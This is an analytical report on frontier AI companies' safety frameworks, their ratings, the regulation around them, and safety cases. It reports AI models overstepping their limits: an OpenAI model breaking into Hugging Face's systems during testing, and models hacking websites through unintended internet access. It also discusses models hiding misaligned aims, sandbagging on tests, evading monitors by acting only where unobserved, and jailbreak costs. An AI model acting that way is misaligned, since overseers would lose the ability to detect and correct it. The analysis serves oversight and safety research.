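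Proof of this kind would also cover less than the criterion requires. A thief could get in with an employee's stolen password, or with the employee's help, even if every verified component worked exactly as specified. And Amazon would need to define precisely which attackers its security has to stop. SaferAI gave Amazon 50% for describing them in words and 0% for describing them in numbers.

The 50% combines with the 90% to give Amazon 74% for security measures, the highest in the study. It contributes less than one percentage point to Amazon's overall score of 18%.

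### Companies that publish part of the argument

Meta and xAI are the main exceptions to the general lack of causal reasoning. Meta sets out the outcomes it wants to prevent, a scenario that could lead to each, and the abilities a model would need to carry out that scenario. One scenario is the fully automated takeover of a large company's network, where the software is up to date and the company follows the best security practices. The model would have to find its way in, gain wider access, move between machines, and steal data or demand a ransom, at a cost well below what criminals charge for the same service. For this, Meta says the model would need to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional.

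xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps at which it restricts its models' help. SaferAI describes this as the only risk model that any company has published in a framework, and the leading practice in the industry.

Meta and xAI explain how harm could happen much better than how they would prevent it. SaferAI gave Meta 10% for its safeguard targets because Meta promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them in measurable terms. On risk treatment as a whole, xAI scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve. xAI states in its framework that it has appropriate information security standards but doesn't describe them. It explains how someone might build a weapon, but readers can't judge whether its filters would stop that person at any of the five steps.

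For models that needed stronger protections, Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to review the system's performance regularly. This would have let someone discover that the protections were failing, if Anthropic chose the right evidence. SaferAI gave these requirements 50% under monitoring.

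### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on far more than their frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from watermarking to whistleblower protection. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about, and could weigh the indicators within an area however they liked. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

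For safety frameworks, the grades in July 2026 were:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed, and credited the company for naming an officer responsible for its policy and for having outside reviews of its risk reports. It liked how Google DeepMind matches security levels to capabilities. It praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its framework handled chemical and biological risks inadequately. It gave xAI some credit for its threat modelling and thresholds, but one criticism was that the thresholds are "effectively non-binding", because it isn't clear that anyone at the company has the authority to act on them.

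Many of the panel's complaints concern whether the promises will last. One reviewer thought that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by giving up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Others objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisers, and that companies rarely set numerical thresholds. These criticisms are reasonable, but most are about adherence or outside scrutiny. In its published reasons, the panel hardly discusses whether any company has shown that its mitigations work.

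The design of the index makes that unsurprising. Under an indicator called Risk Treatment, reviewers judge how far a company "has implemented comprehensive risk mitigation strategies" for securing models, preventing misuse and providing positive evidence of safety, and whether it keeps monitoring them. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a sheet with one row summarising each company's stated measures and another summarising its monitoring. SaferAI has separate criteria for proof, but the sheet gives them no rows of their own. Reviewers can mark a company down for lacking proof or mark it up for a long list of measures, and readers can't tell from the published average which they did.

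The two ratings also aren't independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel did the grading. Both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but because of this overlap, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The raters can interpret the same text differently. According to the institute's sheet, xAI's August 2025 framework sets numerical thresholds for the biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks that remain after mitigations. SaferAI assessed the same version and gave xAI 0% for numerical safeguard targets. It may have counted the thresholds as measures of danger rather than protection. A reader who saw only one of the two ratings would get a different idea of whether any company has a numerical target.

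### Why the raters rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%. The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind ahead, on frameworks and overall. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman also put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, 20% to 5%, in his scorecard AI Lab Watch.

Much of the difference comes from what each rater considers. SaferAI looked only at the frameworks. Meta's has firmer commitments on risk modelling and on watching for new dangers after release, while Google DeepMind's often uses noncommittal wording, such as saying that its mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two raters also considered safety research and the documents companies publish with their models, among other evidence. The institute looked beyond the frameworks even when grading them. Dedicated safety teams helped lift Z.ai and Alibaba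 Cloud to a D−, although neither has ever published a framework.

SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on all public documents, but it later narrowed them to companies' frameworks. It reasoned that a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a report on one model may describe something the company did once. It also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot. The narrower scope leaves out the documents where a company is most likely to put its test results, so a company that scores 25% for proof of safeguards may still have published that proof elsewhere.

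Meta's lead also depends on how the areas are weighted. Meta scores higher in three of SaferAI's four areas, but Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment, 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead overall. The weights reflect SaferAI's judgement of what matters, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate the totals from the published scores. Outsiders can't do that with the institute's grades. However, an expert who is free to choose the weights can heavily penalise one glaring flaw that would lower a company's score by only a point or two in a fixed scheme.

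AI Lab Watch seems to be no longer updated. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute listed the site's last update as 15 September 2025 and said that AI Safety Claims, a companion site by Stein-Perlman, was last updated two weeks before that. The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, but had to add the later work itself.

### What a score can show

The main limit of SaferAI's method, which it acknowledges, is that its criteria can establish whether a company has committed to a process but not whether the process is any good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. It could also score well for promising outside audits even if it hired auditors who lacked the necessary expertise.

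SaferAI nevertheless suggests that companies could make AI substantially safer by closing the gap between the median score and the best passages in the industry, assuming "Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". That assumption is what's in dispute. It may well be true, but the scores can't support it, because SaferAI didn't compare them with any measure of risk.

A company's score can also change when its protections stay the same. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments and lost marks for it. Google DeepMind lost marks for replacing a list of what it would monitor after release, such as attempts at misuse and the results of continued testing, with the phrase "post-market monitoring". Its staff may have kept monitoring the same things. SaferAI acknowledges this problem and the opposite risk, that public ratings might encourage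 companies to write strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

Low marks for proof are still sound evidence that the published argument is weak. A high mark would show less, since SaferAI could give one to a well-described process that doesn't work.

The scores also go out of date. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is for the policy Anthropic had in May 2025, which it rewrote in February 2026. That score includes a mark of 50% for a commitment to pause, which the rewrite dropped. The institute's B− is for version 3.2, from April 2026. Meta has also published a new framework, which covers loss of control, a risk SaferAI had marked it down for omitting. The institute says SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026.

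SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, G42's, which came third. It discloses this prominently, and it doesn't seem to have been generous to G42 on whether mitigations are shown to work, where three of the four scores are 10% or lower. SaferAI also developed most of the benchmark itself, and nobody has published a full set of grades using a different approach. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues includes a direct question about how credible a framework is, but they published only hypothetical grades with it. SaferAI expects that frameworks with high scores on its criteria would also do well on such rubrics. That is doubtful for credibility, because SaferAI doesn't assess whether the processes it rewards would work.

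### Comparing the scores with tests of safeguards

Some newer ratings are based on tests of the models rather than on the frameworks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026 it reported success rates for chemical weapons of 5.7% on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index, launched by the testing company in December, that combines tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, with tests of whether they still answer harmless ones. Figures like these are much closer to the missing *b* than any framework score, but they cover particular models on particular dates and don't bind a company to anything.

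They also allow a rough check on SaferAI's assumption. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to find out what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each broke for under $300.

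SaferAI's scores for misuse safeguards would not have predicted which companies' safeguards held. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same 40% for their measures and the same 25% for proof that the measures work, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held while Google DeepMind's broke easily. SaferAI's overall scores matched the results better. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) scored higher than Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (16%), whose safeguards both broke.

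This is slight evidence that better frameworks go with better protection. Even if the scores were unrelated to the results, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two highest-scoring companies of the four were also the two whose safeguards held. A real link also wouldn't show that the frameworks caused the better protection, because a company that spends heavily on safety can probably afford both a fuller policy and stronger safeguards.

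## Why most frameworks state mitigations without arguing that they work

SaferAI gave companies low marks for proof because they tend to name a mitigation without explaining why they think it is enough. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each do this differently.

### Three passages and what they leave out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to the form of an argument. An appendix lists claims that would justify deploying a dangerous model, safeguards that could support each claim, and ways to test them. One claim is that monitoring can stop malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm. The safeguards for this claim include automatic blocking, human investigators and permanent bans, and the tests include measuring how long OpenAI takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak.

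OpenAI would have to add facts about the attacker to show that monitoring is enough. Suppose a novice needs two months of regular help to make a known pathogen. A jailbreak that OpenAI closes within three days is of little use to them, provided the next one is hard to find. But if the novice needs only one long answer, a fix within three days is far too slow. OpenAI states neither how fast it must patch nor how much help an attacker needs, so a reader can't tell which case applies.

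OpenAI promises to identify, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a threshold for it to reach, but the thresholds aren't in the framework. The overall standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which OpenAI explains as "sufficiently" addressing every plausible known route to severe harm, without defining "sufficiently". OpenAI's announcement of this version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advertised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

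Google DeepMind says that once a model reaches one of its capability levels for misuse, the company will develop and then assess a set of safeguards. These "may include" safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak patching, user verification and bug bounties. As an example of what the assessment could find, it says that the model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks may together imply that attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards.

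That outlines an argument but leaves out the specifics. Google DeepMind would have to state the refusal rate, how hard its testers tried to find jailbreaks, which attackers it had in mind and what it counts as unlikely. It would also need some idea of how many attackers there are. If each has a 1% chance of success, ten attackers will probably all fail, but ten thousand will produce about a hundred successes. The company considers mitigations adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", which it doesn't define.

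Anthropic currently promises that its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This is a firmer benchmark, and someone with access to both sets of classifiers could test it. But the promise lacks an argument that the first classifiers were good enough, and that the same robustness is still enough for a more capable model, which might give an attacker more from a single jailbreak.

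Companies can justify their mitigations briefly. Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strong security for a model that could help people with low to medium resources make weapons of mass destruction. In two sentences, it explains that a theft could be highly damaging, but that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. Because Google DeepMind gives its reasoning, a critic can say exactly where it might fail. For example, a capable criminal gang could steal the weights and sell or leak them to someone less capable.

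### Explanations that developers give

Developers' own statements most strongly support the explanation that the science is immature. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. OpenAI says many of the techniques in its appendix require further research. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

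OpenAI's experience with an earlier test supports this explanation. It used to check its safeguards by rerunning its dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards switched on. In 2025 it dropped this method, calling it flawed, and began assessing each safeguard separately. In the framework, OpenAI didn't explain what the flaw was, but one clear problem is that a model that refuses the test questions gets a low score even if a good jailbreak would get it to answer them. A definite standard can therefore be worse than a vague one if it measures the wrong thing.

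Immature science is a better excuse for failing to prove that mitigations work than for failing to argue that they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can admit large gaps and still be defensible. OpenAI also appears to have more evidence to draw on than its Preparedness Framework suggests. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, the company says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If it has such estimates, however rough, it could explain why it considers the probabilities low enough.

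Developers also say that they can't yet know which measures they will need. Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches the relevant level to choose specific mitigations, based on the threats at that time. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said it couldn't anticipate the right measures for models far beyond the current frontier, and it left its standards for the next level of weapons capability to a future update. OpenAI promised to halt further development of any model at its Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level.

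This explains the gap well for levels that no model has reached, and a promise to stop makes the gap fairly harmless there if the company keeps it. It doesn't explain the gap at levels that models have already passed. Anthropic has chosen its protections against known biological weapons and is using them, so it could argue now that they work. A company can also set a target before it knows which measures will meet it, just as a city can decide how high a flood its barrier must withstand before anyone designs the barrier.

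Astra, the OpenAI model with critical hacking ability, shows how deferral can turn out. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had defined stricter security requirements over the preceding weeks and begun to apply them. OpenAI had not yet revised the framework.

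OpenAI was therefore deciding how strict to be while it already had a valuable model waiting. The requirements may be good, and OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until those workloads could meet them. But the public could not examine the requirements beforehand. Standards fixed years earlier, though, might have suited Astra badly. Constantin reported that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building.

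Developers' own documents give some support to secrecy as a reason why frameworks don't argue that their mitigations work. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes about test results and safeguards, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Google DeepMind attaches similar conditions to what it shares with governments. Both clauses cover disclosures about particular models, so we can only infer that the same concern shapes the frameworks.

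Publishing exactly what triggers a filter would help people evade it. But a company would reveal much less by publishing only the standard its filter must meet, such as that hired experts must fail to extract complete weapon instructions in 100 hours of trying. Amazon published its security measures in detail and evidently didn't think this would help thieves. The need for secrecy is therefore a weak explanation for frameworks that give no argument at all, though it can explain why an argument lacks some details.

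### Explanations that outsiders infer

Developers may also write vaguely to keep their options open. None says so, but their frameworks leave them many options. Google DeepMind treats security as adequate if it reaches the recommended level, or if the company "otherwise" judges it adequate, perhaps because it matches what others apply to similar models. The company may also decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI's leadership can act without its safety advisory group and makes the final decision on accepting any residual risk. A published pass mark would make these powers more awkward to use, because everyone could see when the company had overridden it.

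Companies also have a legitimate reason to leave their choice of mitigations open, since one that promised to use a particular filter couldn't replace it with a better one without breaking its promise. But Google DeepMind also leaves open how much its mitigations must reduce risk. It judges whether they are sufficient partly by "balancing safety with innovation". It may strike a sensible balance, but a reader can't know in advance how much risk it would accept for a given benefit.

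Fear of legal liability is a weaker explanation. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, holds large developers to their own published commitments, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises to block 99% of attacks breaks its commitment if it blocks only 97%, but it can nearly always claim to have kept a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

OpenAI's use of two documents fits this explanation. It designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under the Californian law and says it designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the state can enforce only the designated document, it cannot enforce OpenAI's more ambitious promises. OpenAI gives another reason for the split, saying that the Preparedness Framework is meant to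 advance the science and may define catastrophe differently.

The timing counts against fear of legal liability as the main cause. OpenAI published its "sufficiently minimize" standard in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. The fines are also small for companies of this size, although a company might worry more about private lawsuits in which a missed target would be evidence. And in August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company concerned mainly about liability would be unlikely to ask for that unless it expected the changes to burden its rivals more.

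The evidence that competition explains the missing arguments is mixed. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Google DeepMind thinks that the harm to innovation probably outweighs the benefit of stronger security for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, and that its recommended security levels will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. But neither says that it leaves out arguments to save time, and writing an argument costs little compared with training a model. A pass mark could be expensive, because a finished model might fail it while a rival's model goes on sale.

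That would give companies a motive to avoid fixed standards, though they don't always act on it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. There was no published pass mark to determine how long it should wait, so outsiders can't judge whether two weeks was long enough.

### What the law requires

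A simpler explanation is that, until recently, nobody required companies to argue that their mitigations work. SB 53 changed this only slightly. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the final law requires these companies to publish frameworks that explain how they plan to mitigate catastrophic risks.

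The statute requires a company to describe, among other things, how it applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate before deployment, and uses third parties to assess how effective they are. A company can comply by describing a review process. It doesn't have to include the results in its framework or show that its mitigations meet any particular standard.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. The technology industry had some influence on this outcome. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them. If companies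 helped keep a requirement out of the law, its absence does little to excuse them for not meeting it.

Other American states have taken a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. That consensus need not extend to requiring companies to show that their safeguards are enough.

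The European Union's Code of Practice requires more than a list of safeguards. Companies can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company must justify why a model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed, and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Its mitigations must also withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks.

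The Code still lets each company propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company justifies its decisions in a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a framework that it maintains for the EU. In the section on mitigations, OpenAI says that it documents a justification for accepting the risks, but it doesn't give one there. The full argument may exist and be good, but readers of the public document can't tell.

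Even so, the European requirement seems to have had an effect. OpenAI now commits to recording when its justification might stop holding, in terms that closely follow the Code. The Preparedness Framework it wrote a year earlier has no similar commitment. This is one clause from one company, but it suggests that developers will commit to giving more of the argument that their mitigations work if someone requires it.

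California could still ask companies for more. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (November 2026), describes SB 53 as an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims about risks and how well their practices work. The study treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years, and concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

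An inspector can check a statement that hired attackers failed in 100 hours of trying, but can do little with a statement that safeguards are appropriate. If California accepts frameworks written in general terms, better inspectors will have few precise statements to check. On 18 November, eight days after the study came out, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

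### The defence that a framework is a plan

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a framework is a plan for many models over several years, and that evidence that safeguards work belongs in the documents about each model. OpenAI's framework provides for a Safeguards Report that matches each route to harm with the measures against it, describes how well they work and assesses the residual risk. Google DeepMind requires a safety case for any model that reaches one of its critical levels.

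It makes sense for a framework to state mitigations and leave the evidence that they work to other documents, because the same safeguard can be effective for one release and useless for another. Monitoring can catch people who misuse a model on the company's own servers, but not people who have downloaded the weights. Test results also go out of date when attackers find new jailbreaks. A company that put last year's results in its framework might give readers false confidence.

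The defence is weaker where companies reuse the same protections. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards or stress tests. If so, the general reasons for the safeguards will also carry over from one model to the next, and OpenAI could state them in its framework and revise them when something changes.

The defence also doesn't explain why a plan should leave out the standard that later evidence has to meet. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to including one. It required safeguards that were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and security that made the weights highly protected against theft by non-state attackers. These standards have no numbers, but testers can tell from them which attackers to imitate and that one quick attempt is not enough. Anthropic also promised a written case that the risks from misaligned goals were acceptable for models able to do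 the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Before it had the evidence, it specified that the case would cover, where relevant, the model's capabilities, evidence about its alignment, and the mitigations.

### What is lost without a standard fixed in advance

Suppose hired attackers need 40 hours to find a jailbreak that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. A company that had set a minimum of 100 hours would have to improve the safeguards. A company with no minimum would have to decide whether 40 hours was good enough after seeing the result and knowing what a delay would cost. This can bias the decision even if everyone involved is honest. Medical researchers name a trial's main outcome in advance for much the same reason.

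Outsiders also lose the chance to object in time. A biosecurity expert might know that 40 hours is no obstacle to a determined group, but can't usefully say so until the company reveals that 40 hours is its standard. If the company explains its decision only when it releases the model, people will already be using the model by the time experts can criticize the decision.

Without a stated target, a company's own engineers also lose time, because strong security can take months or years to build. OpenAI recognised in 2025 that reliable safeguards would need "a new level of planning and coordination across the company". When it tightened its requirements for Astra the next year, it had to go through its research workloads one by one, and many still had to be moved to more secure systems. It could have started some of that work earlier if it had stated a target for the Critical level.

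Setting a fixed standard also has drawbacks. A company may choose a bad measure, as OpenAI decided it had done with its repeated capability tests, or tune its safeguards to pass the test without making them much harder to defeat. It would then need to change the standard, and could limit the temptation to choose one that suits it by publishing the new standard and the reasons for it before testing the next model.

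## Where developers do argue: safety cases and risk reports

In a safety case, a developer explains why its safeguards should be enough. It states how much risk it thinks remains and which facts would have to be true for that estimate to be right. When a framework only lists safeguards, readers have to work this out themselves.

### How a safety case is built

The developer begins with one claim about one system in one setting, for example that releasing a chatbot to the public will not noticeably raise the chance of a biological attack. It breaks this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, perhaps that bypassing the safeguards takes a lot of work and that few attackers will do that much. It then either splits each smaller claim again or supports it with evidence, such as a test result. Where the developer has no evidence, it states an assumption. A sceptical reader can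 trace the argument to the exact claim they reject.

A developer can support the main claim by arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. If novices with the model do no better at laboratory work than novices without it, the quality of the safeguards hardly matters. This argument is usually the easiest to check, but it stops holding as models improve, and it depends on testers having drawn out everything the model can do.

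Once a model has the ability, the developer can argue that its mitigations are sufficient. That argument requires evidence about both the mitigations and the people trying to defeat them.

The developer can also argue that the model would not attempt to cause harm on its own initiative. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence for this claim, because a model hiding its aims would also behave well if it recognised the test.

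Developers often combine these arguments. If either of two arguments would be enough alone, the case still holds if one fails, but if the second assumes the first, a flaw in the first can undermine both.

### A worked case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a case of this kind for an imaginary developer of an AI assistant. The developer hires people to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get round them. It then puts that estimate into an uplift model, which calculates how far the extra effort discourages misuse and how much risk is left. The developer keeps updating the calculation after release, so a newly discovered jailbreak raises the estimated risk and prompts a response.

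The numbers in this example are invented to show how such a calculation can work. Suppose that 20 novices a year seriously try to make a pathogen that could cause a catastrophe. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with unrestricted use of it. The developer might base the second figure on trials comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. No trial covers a whole attack, so the developer has to extrapolate from the steps it can safely test. On these figures, an unprotected model would add 0.018 catastrophes a year, or about one every 56 years.

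Now suppose that the hired attackers need 50 hours to find a working jailbreak and that the company closes each one after three days. A novice who needs 60 days of help would have to find 20 jailbreaks, which would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The developer judges that one novice in ten would persist and that the rest would carry on without the model. The added risk falls to 0.0018 a year, or about 1 in 560. If the developer tolerates a risk of up to 1 in 500 a year, it can release the model.

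Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Added risk per year | Within 1 in 500? |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | about 1 in 560 | Yes |
| Two novices in ten persist | about 1 in 280 | No |
| 50 novices try each year | about 1 in 220 | No |
| The model raises the chance of success to 1 in 500 | about 1 in 260 | No |
| Someone shares each new jailbreak, so all 20 use the model | about 1 in 56 | No |

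The safeguard tests supplied only the 50-hour figure. The conclusion depends just as much on the share of novices who persist, and the case fails if that share is above about 11%. No experiment can measure how long would-be mass murderers keep trying, so an honest developer might put the share anywhere between 2% and 50%, which would put the added risk between 1 in 2,800 and 1 in 110. Because that range includes the 11% threshold, the tests would not have settled whether to release the model.

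Sharing jailbreaks undermines the calculation most, because the developer assumes that every attacker has to search for them. If one person posts each new jailbreak online, the other 19 novices can use it without searching, and the safeguards achieve nothing. The developer also assumes that the twentieth jailbreak is as hard to find as the first, but someone who has found one may find close variants of it in an afternoon.

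The case is still much more useful than a list of safeguards, because the developer can learn from it to watch for shared jailbreaks and block them quickly, and a critic can dispute a specific number.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI ask for

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before the general release of a model at one of its critical levels, and a governance body inside the company decides whether the case is adequate. In 2025 the company extended the requirement to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Such a model could do harm without being released to the public. However, the framework does not define an acceptable level of risk, so even a clearly presented case could leave readers unsure what the evidence had to show.

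OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover safety cases for training, before a model is released. An unreleased OpenAI model had shown the need for these when it broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, since a case written for release would have come too late. Arguing that a training run is safe is harder, though, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. The developer has to rely on smaller models and earlier versions of the same model, and a dangerous ability may appear partway through the run.

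Given that difficulty, it is realistic to treat full rigour as an aspiration, as OpenAI does. A company can still set a lower standard that every run must meet before it starts.

### What Anthropic promises in its risk reports

Anthropic has published the longest arguments of this kind. Its earlier policies tied each capability threshold to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), part of its response to competition, instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

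Anthropic makes its own arguments in risk reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its framework, it must cover every public model and any internal model that poses significantly more risk than those it has already reported on. For each threat model, it must describe its evidence and mitigations, discuss how effective the mitigations are, and estimate the absolute risk that remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk and report any noteworthy change in its mitigations since the last report.

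Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small relative to that of other companies' models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve the report and decide how to respond to the risks. If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

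Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the first condition is met, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the second is. The trust can also request a review at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the latest report, notes that the trust had not done so and thinks it should next time.

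### The argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), published on the 14th, describes the company's position as of 15 July. It covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The most capable model it covers is Model 2, an internal model that Mowshowitz reports is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest named model. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%.

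Anthropic's most formal argument is about misalignment. It lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and a model copying itself outside the company. It then divides the risk by the kind of misalignment that might cause it. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "pervasive" if it appears across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it appears only under narrow conditions that testers could miss.

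| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to be mitigated |

For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that mitigations would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so only the evidence for each factor can make the argument persuasive.

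Anthropic, for example, argues that its models would not attempt harm. It considers severe, pervasive misalignment very unlikely because it has not found any in earlier models trained in similar ways. It also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, and believes it would notice behaviour that extreme.

Its argument about mitigation is that a model would have to try many times to do serious damage, and many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, so Anthropic would probably detect at least one and could then limit the harm. If monitors caught only 5% of attempts (an invented figure), a model that made 100 independent attempts would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection entirely. But if the model can tell where it isn't monitored and acts only there, further attempts don't raise the chance of catching it.

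A developer can miss thousands of events as easily as one if the same blind spot hides them all, and Anthropic has itself missed something that happened repeatedly. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only through a large review of its records, prompted by events at OpenAI.

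Most of the case therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, or the ability to evade the company's oversight without leaving signs. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in the equivalent argument was about prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models. The August claim is about what the models can do, which testers can examine more directly. Anthropic found that its models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving important things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions.

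This evidence comes largely from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise them and underperform. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong, in which case many of its other claims would also fail. It also discloses that it exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. That could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, making it less reliable evidence of what the model is doing.

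Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now but rejects Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. The eight routes all require deliberate harm, whereas most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach was, in his view, incidental damage by models pursuing other aims. Anthropic prepared for the eight routes it had thought of, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle a route it hadn't thought of.

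### The filters that were off

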